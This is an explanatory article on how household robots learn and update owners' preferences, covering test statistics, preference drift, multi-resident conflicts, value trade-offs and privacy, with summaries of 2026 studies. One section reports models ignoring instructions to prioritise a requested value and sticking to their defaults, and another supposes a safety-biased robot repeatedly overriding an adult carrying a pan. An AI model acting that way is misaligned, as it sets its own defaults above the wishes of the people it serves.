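1. **Before the first meal.** Ana lists allergies and diets for everyone who will eat, and the robot reads the list back. She also names her ingredients: butter, and cheese added late.
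2. **Meal 1.** The robot makes its standard omelette, weighs the ingredients and records every setting. Ana scores flavour and texture separately.
3. **Meals 2 to 4.** Each meal is a pair of omelettes that differ widely in one setting: salt, then cooking time, then mixing. Ana scores both and says which she prefers.
4. **Meals 5 to 7.** The robot changes several settings at once and spreads the recipes across the range she hasn't ruled out. One of the six is the omelette from meal 1, without a label. If its score has moved by two points or more, the robot should put less trust in small differences between her other scores.
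5. **Meal 8.** Ana compares the recipe with the highest predicted score with her favourite so far, without knowing which is which. If the prediction loses, the robot keeps the favourite.
6. **Meal 9.** The robot repeats the winner with a new box of eggs and adjusts the salt to their weight.
7. **Meal 10.** It cooks the same recipe and asks nothing. If Ana says the omelette is too salty, it reduces the salt by one shake next time and leaves the other settings alone.

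## Testing the result, and what to do when wishes change or conflict

Before Ana lets the robot put her shopping away unsupervised, she should check that it has learned her preferences and not just memorised her examples. She can use a short test to estimate how often it will be right. The estimate may no longer hold if her preferences change, and it doesn't measure how well the robot follows Tom's preferences.

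### Setting up a test

Ana can run the test with a bag of shopping:

1. She picks objects that she didn't use for teaching, including a few that the robot should leave alone, and has it put some of them away in another room.
2. She writes down where each one belongs before the robot starts, so that a plausible guess doesn't change her mind.
3. For each object, she records whether the robot finished the job and, separately, whether it chose the place she wanted.
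4. She compares the robot's choices with where most people would put the same objects.

Suppose the robot handles 22 objects. It drops two and puts away 20, of which 18 end up where Ana wanted. Task success is 20/22, or 91%, and preference satisfaction is 18/20, or 90%. Ana couldn't tell from the combined figure, 18/22 or 82%, whether the robot needs a better grip or more examples.

The unfamiliar room matters because robots can do much worse when the layout changes, as π0.5 did in the *LIBERO-PeRM* tests.

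### What 18 out of 20 means

A score of 90% on 20 objects doesn't mean that the robot will be right 90% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a share *p* of *n* placements is correct, the 95% range is

*(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96

If a robot gets 18 out of 20 test decisions right, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true accuracy is roughly 70% to 97%. A robot that is right only 70% of the time would still get 18 or more correct in about one such test in 28. With 90 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%.

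The formula treats each placement as a separate piece of evidence. If ten of the objects are tins that all follow one rule, their placements are closer to one test of that rule than to ten, so the true range is wider than the formula gives.

The same caution applies to published results. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a real robot arm that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. In one condition, a person revised their dietary preference in a later conversation, then asked only for a sandwich. The robot chose correctly in 20 of 24 steps. The formula gives a range of 64% to 93%, though steps in the same sandwich aren't independent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the robot would ignore a revised preference once in ten steps or once in three.

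#### Comparing with common practice

Ana's robot may also get many objects right without knowing anything about her. Suppose common practice would have put 14 of the 20 in the right place. The taught robot got five of the other six right but misplaced one of the 14. Teaching therefore changed the result for six objects, five for the better and one for the worse. If teaching made no difference, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

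With twice as many objects and a split of ten to two, the chance would be about 2%. Ana can get a clear result with fewer objects by choosing ones she keeps in unusual places, since she would learn almost nothing about the teaching from cutlery kept in a drawer.

### Simulated owners and real ones

To avoid the cost of testing with people, researchers often have a language model play the owner, as in the tests of APRICOT and ADAPT. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic such simulated users are. They had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The same software served both groups.

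The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all their details at once, were rarely unsure, and tried something else after a mistake when a person might have complained. This raised the software's success rate above what it achieved with real people. The simulated customers also rated the software more favorably. The best model scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so switching to a newer model may not solve the problem.

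*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the software look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a manufacturer can't correct the results by simply subtracting a few points. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a test could hide that a product works worse for some families.

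Both studies used customer service, but the same problem probably affects household tests. A simulated Tom might explain that he now washes painted mugs by hand, while the real Tom says "not in there!" or takes the mug out without a word. Simulated owners are still a cheap way to compare methods, but a manufacturer shouldn't use their scores to predict how satisfied customers will be.

#### Trials in people's homes

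*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports a trial in which eight families each lived for about four days with a robot that reminded them about their routines. The researchers wrote a plan for each family beforehand. At the planned time, the robot moved into position and took a picture to check that the moment was suitable before it spoke. The researchers then interviewed at least one parent and one child in each home.

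The trial shows that a robot can follow a family's plan without a researcher in the room. But the researchers supplied the plan, so the trial didn't test whether the robot could learn a routine. The trial also lasted only four days, which is very little time for a routine to change.

A stronger trial would last several weeks and include a change such as the school holidays. The researchers would count corrections each week and compare the robot with one that kept its factory settings. An owner may stop correcting a robot after giving up on it, so they should also ask people how satisfied they are, as ROSETTA's developers did after each remark.

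### Noticing that a preference has changed

Ana may start moving the mugs after the robot puts them away, without ever saying that she wants them somewhere else. Suppose the robot usually gets mugs wrong 5% of the time, and she moves three of the last ten. If her preference hadn't changed, she would move three or more out of ten only about 1.2% of the time, so it has probably changed.

The robot can't treat every such pattern as a change, though. If it keeps track of 30 kinds of object, there is about a 29% probability that at least one will show such a pattern by chance. It also has to recognise what counts as moving something back. A mug on another shelf may be a correction, but a mug on the table probably means that someone is having tea. The robot also has to consider that Tom may have moved the mug.

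Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, use prediction errors in a similar way. Their software predicts how much a person will like something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps a running average of its errors:

*new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error*

If an error is larger than the average error so far, the software becomes less certain about the features of that choice but stays confident about the rest. Suppose the robot predicts 0.8 for a peppery omelette and Ana gives it 0.3. The error of 0.5 is larger than the previous average of 0.1, so the robot becomes less certain about how much pepper she likes and tries other amounts. It doesn't have to relearn how long she likes her eggs cooked. The added uncertainty grows with the square of the error, so an error of 0.5 adds 25 times as much as an error of 0.1.

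The researchers tested the method by having it choose chatbot answers for 1,500 people, with artificial changes in their preferences. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points, and always picking the current best guess by 4.0 points. It hasn't been shown to work on a household robot, where one low score from Ana may reflect a bad night's sleep rather than a change in her preferences.

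#### Why asking first isn't enough

A robot that relies on asking questions can fail to notice that its owner's preferences have changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, had software choose objects and places for 40 simulated people in homes and offices. They tested what it had learned, gave everyone new preferences, let it learn again, and retested it.

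| How the software learned | Right choices before the change | Right choices after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections, with or without questions | About 68–71% | About 68–69% |

After the change, the software that only asked questions did worse than software with no memory. Its notes contained a clear answer, so it didn't ask and couldn't learn that the answer was out of date. Corrections solved this because they arrive whether or not the robot is uncertain. But the simulated people responded to mistakes far more reliably than a busy family would. A home robot should therefore also check an old preference from time to time, especially if a mistake would be hard to notice.

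### Forgetting old evidence or asking again

Once the robot detects a possible change, it can give old evidence less weight. Suppose Ana has put mugs on the left shelf every day for 60 days, then switches to the right. If the robot halves the weight of each placement every 30 days, the right shelf overtakes the left after 25 days. Halving the weight every three days cuts this to about three days. But then a month-old placement counts about a thousandth as much as a new one, so the robot would practically forget anything Ana does once a month.

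No single rate of forgetting old preferences suits both permanent and temporary changes. *AdaHome* (2026), a study of a smart-home assistant, includes both kinds of change, along with routines that stay the same. One comparison system that looked up earlier exchanges settled on a new preference in 2.0 turns on average, but it adapted successfully in only 30.0% of cases.

Some changes also recur. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes in which one resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that normally stays in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. The robot has to find objects by searching up to three rooms, without being told about the illness.

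The researchers compared robots that kept every sighting of an object with robots that kept only notes, which a language model rewrote each night. They measured how far the share of correct first guesses fell on the first day of each illness, for objects that changed rooms:

| What the robot kept | Fall at first illness | Fall at second illness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of rooms for each object, most recent first | 59 points | 31 points |
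| All sightings, read by a language model | 47 points | 25 points |
| All sightings and written notes | 57 points | 29 points |
| Notes with conditions attached | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes in a "playbook" | 66 points | 63 points |

Robots that kept their sightings coped about twice as well with the second illness as with the first, while those with only notes hardly improved. The notes recorded where things went but not why. In a larger set of ten homes, a week after the first illness, 426 notes placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none of them mentioned that anyone had been sick. When the researchers told one system the cause, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later rewrite deleted the cause.

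The repeated illness was tested in only three simulated homes, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result is still a good reason to keep old sightings, with their dates, when a routine changes. The robot can then follow recent evidence for everyday choices and return to older evidence if the old pattern reappears.

Asking can reveal the reason for a change, which the sightings don't show. After Ana moves the third mug, the robot could ask, "Is this just for now, or from now on?" If she answers that Tom has hurt his shoulder and can't reach the left shelf, the robot should save that reason with the new rule and not let an automatic rewrite remove it. It can then ask about the shelf again when Tom recovers.

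### Homes with several residents

If two owners, Ana and Tom, want different things, the robot may treat their disagreement as a single preference that keeps changing, so it has to record who moved each object. Even then, it needs a rule for deciding between them, since the robot control model π0.5 often followed neither of two conflicting instructions in the *LIBERO-PeRM* tests.

Many systems learn from only one person. *COMMET* (2025) covers cases where someone else is using the space the robot needs or gives it an order during a chore. GPT-4o picks a response based on how the robot's user has wanted such conflicts handled before. If Tom is chopping onions where Ana's robot needs to unpack the shopping, whether it waits would depend on Ana's past choices, and Tom's wishes would count only as much as she usually lets them.

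*A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) suggests considering how flexible each person is. Someone who always watches one channel on Sunday evenings has a stricter preference than someone who will watch anything. A robot that favored the stricter person could settle many small disputes, such as who gets a shelf, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate how strict their preferences are.

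Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose weighing people's reasons. Each option and each reason starts with a score between 0 and 1, and reasons can support or attack an option. If *E* is the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers, and τ is its starting score, its final strength is

*τ + (1 − τ) · E² / (1 + E²)* if *E* is positive

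*τ − τ · E² / (1 + E²)* otherwise

Suppose the mugs could go on a low shelf or a high one, and both options start with a strength of 0.5. Ana can't reach the high shelf, which counts in favor of the low one and scores 0.9. Tom wants the low shelf for cereal, which counts against putting the mugs there and scores 0.4. For the low shelf, *E* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so its strength rises to 0.6. The high shelf's strength falls to 0.4, so the robot puts the mugs on the low shelf.

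If a toddler comes to stay, a new reason against the low shelf might score 0.8. *E* then becomes −0.3, the low shelf's score falls to 0.46 and the high shelf's rises to 0.54. The robot moves the mugs to the high shelf and can explain why.

Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a frailty assessment. The calculation is easy to inspect, but the result depends on starting scores that someone has to choose. Ana and Tom could agree on every reason and still argue about whether reaching a shelf should score 0.9 or 0.5.

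For most homes, simpler rules are probably enough to start with:

- **A shared shelf:** the robot keeps the current arrangement until both people agree to change it, or gives each of them part of the shelf.
- **A child's room:** the child decides where toys and books go, and the parents set limits for safety and hygiene.
- **A guest:** the guest decides about their own food, luggage and body, and the residents decide about the rest of the house.

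Under these rules, the wishes of the person most affected take priority, regardless of who bought the robot. The rules don't settle everything. For example, a teenager may be happy with a floor covered in clothes.

### When a wish conflicts with safety, privacy or autonomy

Some disagreements are about values as well as where things belong. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested how models that could plan for household robots choose between competing values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could reasonably either clean the floor first, so that nobody slips, or comfort her first.

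The revised *RobotValues* benchmark has 8,707 scenes, with an average of about seven possible actions each. The first version, from June 2026, had about 10,000 scenes. Language models wrote the scenes from profiles of real survey respondents in 64 countries, then wrote how the people in each scene might react to every action. These reactions were then used to infer which value each action served. An image generator produced the robot's view, and software and one of the researchers removed faulty scenes.

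Han and colleagues gave ten vision-language models two tasks. When the models could choose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's behaviour. They less often chose actions that protected privacy or sensitive information.

The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the action a model chose by default, the models picked a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases. When it conflicted with the default, they did so in only 13% to 25%. Individual models dropped by 48 to 61 percentage points.

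Part of the drop comes from the scenes, because fewer of the available actions served the requested value when it conflicted with the default. Random guessing would have scored about 35% in the matching cases and 20% in the conflicting ones. But six of the ten models did worse than guessing in the conflicting cases, so they often stuck to their default choice despite the instruction.

Misunderstanding explains only some of these failures. Even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction at most 29% of the time. More specific instructions helped a little, raising the range to 16–31%. Han and colleagues got a much larger gain by training one small model on the benchmark, which raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%.

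The benchmark tested mostly small, openly available models and left out general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may follow such instructions better. The models also picked actions from a list and didn't control a robot. The results give reason to be cautious about relying on a sentence in the robot's instructions, but they don't show how often a robot on sale would fail to follow its owner's wishes.

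For Tom, "Don't enter the bathroom when the door is closed" is a better instruction than "respect my privacy", because a separate program can check it before the robot moves. The manufacturer should test such rules in situations where the robot would otherwise break them, such as when it hears a tap running in the bathroom.

An owner's wish shouldn't always win, either. It should count for less when someone else bears the consequences:

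| Ana's request | What it conflicts with | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her boxes on the stairs | Tom's safety | Clear a path and tell her |
| Report when Tom gets home | Tom's privacy | Decline unless Tom has agreed |
| Throw away Tom's old newspapers | Tom's right to decide about his things | Stack them and ask Tom |
| Let her carry a heavy pan herself | Her own safety | Offer help, then let her do it |

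The last request is different because the main risk is to Ana herself. A robot that strongly favours safety by default might keep taking the pan from her, which would be a poor way to treat an adult in her own kitchen.

### What the robot records about the household

A robot has to keep some record of people's habits to learn them. Wang and Srivastava's robots store each object they see, its position, the time and the names of the people in the room. This takes less than 75 KB a day, or about 27 MB a year, so a household robot could easily store it all.

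Even a small record of where a robot has seen objects can reveal private information. The sightings that help it find a glass on the nightstand also suggest that someone is ill. If Tom's mug is on his desk at three every morning, the record suggests that he isn't sleeping. Deleting the video and keeping only a list of objects removes faces and letters, but not this kind of information.

Tau's cleaning robots stream video to remote operators at the company's headquarters, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). Tau keeps unblurred footage indefinitely to train its models unless the customer asks the company to delete it, and says the low price reflects the value of the data. Customers can keep the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom. The reporter who tried the service also put away her mail and taped paper over her photographs before the robots arrived.

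A robot can't learn its owner's habits if she hides everything from it, so there is a strong reason to keep the personal part of the software at home. That part can be small. APOLLO's model of one person's arrangements runs on an ordinary processor, and *AdaHome* uses small language models that run locally. The program in *PEARL* has about 100,000 adjustable numbers, runs in milliseconds without a graphics processor, and leaves the large model it works with unchanged. A manufacturer could supply the general skills without receiving personal details such as where Ana keeps her medicine.

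If the robot needs outside help with an unfamiliar object, it can send the object's name without a picture of the room. If a remote operator is helping, the robot could blur the background and ask permission for each session. It should also keep an encrypted backup of Ana's preferences so that she doesn't have to teach it everything again when the robot breaks.

Keeping the data at home doesn't protect residents from one another. Ana could use the robot's memory to find out when Tom came home or what he ate. Each adult should be able to see and delete the records about them, and the robot should answer questions about where the scissors are without saying who used them last.

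The robot should explain that deleting records can make it perform worse later. When Wang and Srivastava erased all sightings from the first illness, the robot with the simple list of rooms did as badly at the start of the second illness as it had at the start of the first. Tom may decide to accept this so that the robot forgets the week he was ill.
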